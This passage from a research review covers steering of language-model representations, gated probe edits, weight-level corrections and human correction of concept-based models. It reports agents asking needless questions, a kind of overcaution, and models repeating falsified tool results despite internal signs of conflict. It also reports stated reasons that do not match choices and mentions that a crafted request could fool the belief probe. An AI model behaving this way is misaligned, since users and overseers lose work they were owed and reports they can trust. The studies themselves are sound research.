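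| Interventions, written instruction | 80 | 66 | 82 |
| Interventions, gated edit | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| All failures, no change | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| All failures, gated edit | 24 | 17 | 16 |

The gated edit lowered the burden by 73%, 91% and 87%. Both the burden and the number of interventions overstate the benefit, because the overseer checks less as its trust rises. In the second run it never intervened, although 17 failures occurred. The burden also depends on which episodes the overseer happens to check. Repeating the first run's simulation with different random choices gave reductions ranging from 45% to 95%. The total number of failures is the better measure. It fell by between 74% and 83%, and a human annotator who didn't know which episodes had the edit similarly found 81% fewer that needed an intervention.

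The written instruction's failure is striking, but it involves only one wording and one small model. It shows that an edit can succeed where a particular instruction fails, but it is little evidence of how better instructions or better models would perform.

The gated edit also made the agent slightly more likely to act on an ambiguous request when it should have asked. Each run had about 100 ambiguous requests, and the agent acted without asking on 11, 8 and 9 of them, up from 8, 6 and 5. That is only nine more errors in total, but sending the wrong draft can do far more harm than asking a needless question, and the burden formula counts each as one intervention. A request written to fool the belief probe could also make the gate force this error.

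The gate seems to matter more than the exact direction of the edit. In the Gemma model, a direction calculated from two instructions, one to always ask and one to never ask, lowered the burden by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction learned from the overseer's labels. In the Qwen model, a direction calculated the same way had no useful effect.

A simpler test would keep the gate but force the reply to begin with the word for an action, without changing the representation. This might work as well as editing when there are only two kinds of reply. The reported comparisons don't include it, so the experiment supports the gate more strongly than it supports editing.

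Zavattari and colleagues also describe another fault, which did not need editing of internal representations. In 45% to 67% of episodes across three models, their agents repeated a question that the user had just answered. The software had left the agent's own question out of the next prompt. When the researchers put it back, the fault disappeared in both models they tested.

### Moving the correction into the weights

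A gated edit needs two probes and access to the network whenever the agent runs. To avoid these requirements, the researchers trained small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, on the overseer's corrections and on the model's own good replies. One version added weights only around the layers where the edit had worked, and the other added them to every layer.

To pass, a version had to at least halve both the interventions and the burden. It could lose no more than ten of about 100 useful questions and no more than five points on a test of general ability.

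| Model | Runs passed, selected layers | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the Qwen model, training the selected layers reduced the burden by 84% to 86%, to a lower level than the gated edit reached on the same requests. Training all layers made the model ask 11 to 14 fewer useful questions per run and repeat questions that the user had already answered. In the Gemma model, training all layers caused neither problem, but training the selected layers made the model stop asking questions entirely, even when all 100 requests were ambiguous.

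Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which version would work, but both failed on new models. On this evidence, training all layers is the better default, since it passed nine of ten runs outside the Qwen model. Researchers can't determine where to make a permanent change just by finding the layer where an edit works.

### Generosity and forgiveness in games

Activation steering has only recently been applied to economic games, where the best decision also depends on what another player will do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) lists just two earlier studies. One used directions for demographic traits to change how much money a model gave away. The other, *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), used the version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights.

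Researchers collected altruistic and selfish replies to 50 moral dilemmas and used the average difference between a language model's representations of the two as a direction for altruism. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when they added three times the altruism direction. Subtracting the direction didn't reliably make the model selfish. When they subtracted more than twice the direction, its offers in two of the games started to rise again. When they added or subtracted large multiples, the replies became repetitive, and the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its choice.

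More troublingly, in games where the other player had betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering towards forgiveness made the model send less money. Another language model rated its replies as more forgiving, so an evaluation of the text alone would have counted the steering as a success. In those replies, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and proposed small amounts of around $30.

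Sun and Zhang also built directions for the model's expectations of others, which are closer to statements of fact, such as "the other player will share". These directions changed the model's predictions of the other player's behaviour more than the directions for its own altruism and forgiveness did. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity partly separately from that of other players. The test covered only predictions, so it doesn't show whether making the model expect more generosity would change its own choices.

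In the main games, the steered model made a single decision, and other players had no chance to respond. Huh and Mohapatra, in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, learn their edits from records of agents interacting over time instead of from written examples of a trait. They report consistent improvements in social and strategic performance across several families of open models, in cooperative, competitive and mixed games.

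### Rejecting a wrong answer without finding the right one

Agents also depend on tools, which can return wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) falsified the results of web searches, summaries and calculations to measure how often agents pass such errors on. In their steering experiment, three models had to solve 100 arithmetic problems with a program that runs code. The researchers multiplied or divided each number the program returned by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

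Probes could almost perfectly distinguish the models' representations after correct tool results from those after false ones (AUROC of at least 0.993), even though the models had accepted both. Yang and colleagues used the average difference between the two groups as a direction and added it to the models' representations from the first tool result onwards.

| Model | Strength | Gave the false result | Correct answer despite the false result | Correct answer when the tool worked |
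|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |

Weak steering helped the Qwen model, which gave 13 fewer false results and six more correct answers. The other two models passed on slightly fewer errors, but accuracy fell in one and barely changed in the other. Strong steering nearly eliminated the Qwen model's false results, mostly because the model could then hardly solve the problems, even with a working tool.

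Lack of ability doesn't explain the small gains in accuracy, because without any tool the three models solved between 66% and 85% of the 300 problems from which these were drawn. Rejecting a false result helps only if the model then works out the answer itself, which the edit didn't reliably make it do. In the Gemma model, a push of −0.5, toward correct tool results, raised accuracy from 17% to 36%, so the direction can't be a simple control for how much the model trusts its tools.

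The researchers found a similar gap in a version of the Qwen model that writes out its reasoning. In the calculations where it passed on a false result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time and the correct value 73% of the time. As with the needless questions, the relevant information was present but didn't determine the reply.

Instructions gave a steadier improvement. Telling agents to check suspicious calculations another way lowered the share of false results from 40% to 30% on average across six models, while accuracy with a working tool stayed at 99.9%. The comparison with steering is rough because only three of the six models were in the steering test. Changing the source of the false numbers had a much larger effect. When the same numbers came from the user instead of a tool, the models repeated them in only 1.8% of cases. Other changes to the task may explain some of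 that difference, but it suggests that developers should look at how information reaches an agent before they edit its representations.

### Side effects and comparisons with prompting

An edit that produces the desired trait can still make the reply less relevant and less coherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They added a direction at one layer and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 100. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 when a prompt described the behaviour instead.

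As steering strength increased, the desired trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The averages cover all trials, so they may include many at needlessly high strengths and make steering look worse than it would be after careful tuning. For one behaviour examined more closely, speaking as a vegan, a direction based on more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering would work.

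The results also varied with the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting (90.8 against 87.9). For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This conclusion is reasonable, though they tested only one layer. It doesn't apply directly to a correction such as "there is a car nearby", which sets a single property that the network already computes.

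A newer comparison, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested prompting and several steering methods on tasks closer to what agents do. It used three models with eight or nine billion weights. Each cell below gives the success rates without prompting or steering, with a prompt, and with the best steering method.

| Task | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
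|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a required format | 3%, 96%, 39% | 1%, 91%, 28% | 1%, 90%, 34% |
| Deciding whether to use a tool, ask or decline | 32%, 41%, 42% | 26%, 41%, 29% | 39%, 66%, 46% |
| Making that decision and then completing the request | 13%, 25%, 18% | 2%, 21%, 4% | 21%, 45%, 27% |
| Completing a conversation with several tool calls | 8.3%, 9.5%, 10.5% | 3.0%, 4.7%, 7.0% | 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.2% |

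The comparison is biased toward steering, because the best of five or six steering methods is chosen for each cell after the results are known. Prompting still won most of the tests, often by a wide margin. Steering did best in the long conversations, but with the Qwen model its lead over prompting was six conversations out of 600.

The format test shows the same limit as the public figures. Steering could often make a model write in lower case, but no method made a model end its reply with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" For a request that specific, writing it in the prompt is the better choice.

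Steering shortened the Llama model's reasoning by at most 23%, and the method that did so lowered accuracy from 51% to 34%. A prompt shortened the reasoning by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47%. In the other two models, steering hardly changed the length of the reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with the needless-question study, where an instruction hurt and an edit helped. The two studies used different models and instructions, and they also applied their edits differently. Cai and colleagues tested methods that steer whether or not the model is about to make a mistake, while Zavattari and colleagues edited only when two probes disagreed, which indicated a needless question. Software could gate a prompt in the same way, adding "this request is clear, so act on it" only when the probes disagree. Comparing the gated prompt with the gated edit would separate the benefit of knowing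 when to intervene from the benefit of editing the representation.

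## What happens when people make the corrections

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a frozen network makes more accurate decisions when people correct it through a probe. The closest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models and from chatbots whose users can adjust the model's representation of them or the style of its replies.

Real people sometimes state wrong values and leave many errors uncorrected. In most of these studies they also make the final decision, whereas the simulated tests treated the network's output after a correction as the result. Even a perfect correction therefore doesn't improve the decision if the person ignores the new output or had already chosen the right answer.

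### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, with 705 people in two experiments. In one, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

A concept bottleneck model predicted six yes-or-no concepts for each item, such as "time pressure" for an email or "striped chest" for a bird. Each person classified ten items and got no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. One group worked without help, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the six concepts. A fourth group could also switch each concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

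| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than no help, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. For birds, showing people the answer alone didn't help significantly, but showing it with concepts did, whether or not people could edit them. Letting people edit the concepts added at most one percentage point over just showing them.

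Seeing the concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

People changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, and for emails, 22% and 9%. Because most values are right to begin with, even these low rates of changing right values can spoil many of them. Suppose a person classifies ten items and sees ten wrong values and 50 right ones. At the rates for birds, that person would fix 3.3 values and spoil 2.5. At the rates for emails, the person would fix 2.2 and spoil 4.5. Some of the changes to right values were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to explore how the answer would change.

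Accuracy was 88% on birds for which people had edited at least one concept and 79% on the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues attribute this difference between the tasks partly to the vagueness of the email concepts. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. If experts disagree this often about whether an email has an "operational tone", it's hard to say which edits are corrections.

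Corrections also could not have improved the email model much. On 1,000 test emails, it was right 92.3% of the time with its own concept predictions and about 93% of the time with the dataset's concept labels, so correcting every concept to match those labels would have raised its accuracy by less than one point. The email experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are bad at correcting models.

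### The people who never edited

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the editing group's accuracy for birds rose to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). Excluding them made no difference to the email results.

This comparison favours editing because it excludes the least active people from one group and nobody from the other. Judging from the reported averages, the people who never edited birds scored about 77%. The group that saw only the model's answer probably included similar people, but they couldn't be identified because nobody in that group could edit. With everyone included, the comparison is 83% against 79%, which is not a significant difference.

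Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy on emails. That argument is only moderately convincing, since effort may matter more with birds, where a careful look at the chest can settle the question. A better test would randomly require some people to check every concept before answering, so that motivation couldn't determine who edits.

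The researchers also excluded 38% of the participants in the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed these checks, 130 had no support and only nine could edit. The people left in the group without support were probably unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

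### Whether the teams beat the model

The teams with concepts scored 82% to 83%, above both the unaided people and the model's 80%. This meets the definition of complementarity, but only narrowly. To see where the lead comes from, let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $a$ the team's accuracy on items the model gets right, and $b$ its accuracy on items the model gets wrong. The team beats the model if

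$$(1-p)\,b > p\,(1-a),$$

that is, if people rescue more of the model's errors than they spoil of its right answers. In the bird experiment with editable concepts, $a$ was 89% and $b$ was 60%. Out of ten birds, a person rescued 1.2 of the two the model got wrong and spoiled about 0.9 of the eight it got right. The net gain was 0.3 birds, or three percentage points.

Bogani and colleagues describe statistical tests only between the groups, not between any group and the model. If the roughly 860 answers in the group were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and a three-point lead would be a little over two standard errors. This calculation overstates the certainty, because each person gave ten answers and the whole experiment used only 20 photographs, four of which the model misclassified.

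The lead also depends on how often the model is wrong. At the rates above, people would beat the model only if its accuracy were below about 85%. The bird model's accuracy on its full test set was 81.4%, so the bird experiment was close to normal conditions. The email model's was 92.3%, but the researchers chose items that raised its error rate in the experiment. For people who saw the email concepts but couldn't edit them, the reported averages imply $a \approx 87\%$ and $b = 68\%$. With a model that is 92.3% accurate, those rates would give a team accuracy of about 85%, seven points below the model alone. People might do better on ordinary emails, since the researchers chose many that others had found difficult, but they would have to do much better to match the model.

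The bird result is therefore the more credible sign of complementarity, and it is unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of generative AI found that teams did worse on average than the better partner. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) cites an earlier 2024 meta-analysis by the same group as evidence that this problem is especially pronounced in decision-making.

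### Better concepts without better decisions

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept corrections with twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model suggested a diagnosis based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could adjust each concept with a slider.

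Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 edits. The edits generally made the concepts more accurate, but the clinicians who made them were right only slightly more often than the others (78.6% vs. 78.0%). A study this small could have missed a moderate benefit. The model alone was right on 70% of these images, but no group worked without the model, so the clinicians might have scored 78% unaided.

The concepts can improve while the diagnosis stays wrong because a model doesn't weigh every concept equally. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma when

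$$3c_1 + c_2 + c_3 > 2.5,$$

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It wrongly detects all three in a harmless growth, so its score is 5. A doctor corrects $c_2$ and $c_3$ but overlooks $c_1$. Two of the three concepts are now right instead of none, but the score is 3 and the diagnosis is still melanoma. In the actual study, only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis.

Correcting a wrong diagnosis doesn't help the team if the doctor would have overruled it anyway. Furby and colleagues also classify 45 of the edits as exploration rather than correction, because the clinician moved the slider to an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once.

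Their second experiment used Blackjack, where a player can read the cards correctly without knowing the best move. Each of 104 players played one game alone and then 14 with suggestions from a model. The model's concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time, while the other, which misread some of the cards, chose it 81.3% of the time.

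| What players saw | Team accuracy, accurate model | Team accuracy, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move and editable concepts, players who edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Move and editable concepts, players who didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Other groups also saw a heat map of the parts of the image the model had used. Of the 52 players who could edit, 23 did. Seeing the concepts significantly improved accuracy in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Players who edited did not do significantly better than those who could have but didn't (p = 0.195).

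With the less accurate model, the players who edited beat the model by three points, and those who didn't edit beat it by almost nine. That fits the idea that corrections help people who know a fact but not the best action. But the two groups had only 13 players in total, and the players chose for themselves whether to edit. With the accurate model, there was almost nothing to correct, and every group did far worse than the model would have done alone.

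### Too much trust and too little

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. Clinicians agreed with its first diagnosis in 82% of the cases they didn't edit and 66% of those they did. Since the model was right about 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that people who didn't edit trusted it too much and that editing brought trust closer to the right level.

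Agreement is a poor measure of over-trust. A clinician could agree with exactly 70% of the diagnoses and still reject many of the correct ones. People also chose which cases to edit, and they may have edited because they already disagreed. Measuring over-trust would require knowing how often people abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion, but this study didn't record their judgements before they saw the suggestions.

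The clearest failure among Blackjack players was that they trusted the model too little. They agreed with the accurate model's first suggestion only 80% of the time, although it was almost always right. Furby and colleagues also warn of over-trust, because players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had edited concepts (87%, compared with 77% on other moves) without being significantly more accurate. The 87% counts agreement with either the original suggestion or any later one, so players who tried several settings had more chances to agree. Agreement with the model's final suggestion alone was 83%.

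Bogani and colleagues found weak evidence that editing lowers trust. For birds, people who edited gave a median rating of 4 out of 7 to the statement that the model "can perform the task better than a novice human user", while people who saw only the model's answer gave it a median of 5. Answers to the other seven questions about trust did not differ significantly, and the comparison again leaves out people who could have edited but never did.

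Visible mistakes in the concepts can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, people who couldn't edit tended to reject the model's correct answers more often when it had got more of the concepts wrong, while people who could edit showed no such tendency. Perhaps they fixed the mistake and saw that the answer stayed the same. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042), but it suggests that editing can help people find out whether a mistake affects the answer, a benefit that experiments with simulated humans can't show.

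### Deciding when to ask a person who may be wrong

The rules for choosing which concept to check usually assume that the person knows the answer. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption. Their model learns, separately for each concept and for the final answer, whether to make its own prediction or defer to a person. In training, a wrong prediction costs 1. Deferring costs a fixed amount $\lambda$, plus 1 if the person is wrong. If $e_M$ and $e_H$ are the probabilities that the model and the person are wrong in a given case, the best choice is to ask when

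$$e_H + \lambda < e_M.$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bird's crown and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Asking a person who is right 80% of the time lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.25, but asking one who is right 60% of the time raises it to 0.45. A rule based on the model's uncertainty could select the same question for both people.

To learn this, the model needs examples of the person's answers as well as the correct ones. Pugnana and colleagues mostly simulated the person's answers. On synthetic data, the simulated experts were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. For CIFAR-10, they used real people's recorded labels for the final class but assumed perfect answers about the concepts. For birds, they generated concept answers from the uncertainty recorded by the original annotators.

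When $\lambda$ was below 0.05 on the synthetic data, the model handed over every final decision and team accuracy reached 100%. Team accuracy alone doesn't show that the model had stopped contributing to the final answer, so Pugnana and colleagues also report coverage, the share of predictions that the model makes itself.

The model's training loss counts every concept error equally, whether or not the concept affects the final answer, so the model may prompt people for help with a concept that makes no difference. Many participants in the other studies never made an edit, which suggests that some requests for help would go unanswered.

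Probe edits have a similar problem, because they usually treat the person's statement as certain. In the earlier example, the probe gave a 0.7% probability that a car was nearby. Suppose the person reports a car 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. If the probe's estimate is reliable and the person's errors are independent of it, a report of a car multiplies the odds by $0.90/0.05 = 18$, which raises the probability to about 11%. An edit that continues until the probe gives 99.9% gives the report far too much weight.

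However, stopping at 11% could be worse if dirt on the camera has made the probe wrong with high confidence, because the car will keep driving when the person's report matters most. The right target depends on both how often the person makes mistakes and how reliable the network is under the current conditions.

### Adjusting chatbots by hand

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) let people use probes to edit a frozen language model's representation of its user. They trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from that representation, and displayed the results in a panel beside the chat. Each of the 19 participants could overwrite a value, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the software then added a steering direction at ten layers while the model wrote its reply.

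In tests without participants, the probes that read the user's traits most accurately were not the best for steering the model's replies. For age, the best reading probe was 98% accurate, but edits based on reading probes changed the replies as intended for only 27 of 30 questions. Probes trained at a different point in the conversation were 96% accurate, and edits based on them changed the replies as intended for all 30.

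Participants reported that seeing the model's representation of them helped them notice biased replies, and that being able to change it made them feel more in control. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions. The edits could change things unrelated to the user. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

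People are rarely wrong about their own age, so this kind of correction avoids much of the problem of human error. It also gives the model information it couldn't know for certain. Corrections had the same advantages in a 2023 study by Mysore and colleagues, cited by Furby and colleagues, where people edited the interests that a recommender system had inferred for them. The accuracy of its recommendations improved by 20% to 47%. People who classify sparrows have less to add because they look at the same photograph as the model.

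In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as choosing gifts and restaurants. Three versions of the chatbot used steering directions taken from the weights of linear probes, and a fourth had no steering. In the first version, people set a slider, for example between "budget" and "luxury". In the second, they began by choosing between pairs of sample replies, and the software calculated the setting from their choices. The third adjusted the setting according to what they wrote.

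Bo and colleagues compared the preferences people had stated beforehand with those expressed in the chatbot's replies. The correlation was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 after the sample replies, 0.26 when the software learned from messages and 0.11 without steering. Only the first two correlations were significant. These figures come from a small model and an automatic comparison with restaurant reviews, and the researchers describe the version without steering as a relatively weak baseline.

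The closer match didn't significantly raise ratings for satisfaction, perceived control or willingness to use the chatbot again. People did give all three steered versions higher ratings for how well they expected the chatbot to remember their preferences. Six people gave their highest rating to the slider, five to learning from messages and three to the sample replies. One participant's choice between samples led to a strong budget setting that they didn't want. The setting stayed in force, so they had to ask repeatedly for luxury gifts to counteract it.

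Writers reported a clearer benefit in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026). The software generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main directions in which the model's representations of them vary, and turns these directions into sliders with labels such as "formality". Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five with written requests.

| | Written requests | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
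| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median rating of mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Median rating of success, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Participants who felt more in control | 7 | 9 |
| Participants who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

All 16 participants found the sliders relevant to what they wanted to change, yet 15 said they wouldn't have thought of asking for the same changes in words. Sliders can therefore help people discover what they want as well as state it. But participants disagreed about whether a slider changed only what its label described, and 13 checked the changes in a view that marked every altered passage.

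An imprecise edit does little harm in writing because the writer can stop when the text looks right, but someone who corrects a medical model usually can't tell by looking whether the diagnosis is right. Nobody independently rated the finished texts, so the study shows that the sliders saved effort, but not that they improved the writing.

### Rewriting a teammate between rounds

When an agent acts repeatedly, a person has to intervene as it acts or change its behaviour in advance. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), developers steered teams of language-model agents by editing the messages they exchanged. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Chang and colleagues let people rewrite an agent's policy. Fifty people played with an artificial partner in Overcooked, a game in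 which two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as possible. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

For most participants, the partner's policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action such as "get an onion". Ten people could change the tree's questions, its actions and the probability of each action between rounds, with no time limit. Others had a fixed tree, which some could see and some couldn't, or a tree that the software retrained after each round. The last ten played with a fixed neural network.

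In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could rewrite the tree outscored those with a fixed one and improved significantly over the four rounds. Seeing the tree without being able to rewrite it had no measurable benefit. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other, rewriting the tree gave no significant advantage.

In the kitchen with the barrier, the neural network was a better partner than any of the trees. In the other kitchen, its lead over the rewritten trees was not significant. It had started well ahead there, averaging 295 points in simulated games, compared with 171 for the tree. Rewriting thus recovered some of the performance the team had lost by using a policy simple enough for people to read. None of the groups in that kitchen came close to the 408 points that two agents scored by following a simple cooperative rule.

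In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people familiar with decision trees improved more. A probe edit wouldn't require that familiarity, but the person would have to make it during play, and people under time pressure will miss some corrections.

Missed corrections can leave an agent worse off than no corrections at all. Suppose it can take a safe route worth 0.5 points or a longer one that leads to a fork, where one turn is worth 1 point and the other −1. Left alone, the agent takes the safe route. A person can correct it at the start and again at the fork, but makes each correction only with probability $\alpha$. Without the second correction, the agent turns at random, which is worth 0 on average. The expected score is

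$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.5 + \alpha^2.$$

The score is 0.74 at $\alpha = 0.8$ but 0.44 at $\alpha = 0.25$, which is less than the agent would have scored alone. The corrections help only if the person makes more than half of them.

Dieckow and Murena derived this result for the reverse situation, in which a machine gives perfect advice to a person who follows only some of it. In their simulations, advice that allowed for the person's habits did better than advice that assumed full compliance, especially when the person rarely followed advice. Editing software could apply the same idea by treating a stated fact as true until the person withdraws it. The person would then need to state the fact only once, but if they forgot to withdraw it when it stopped being true, the agent would keep acting on it.
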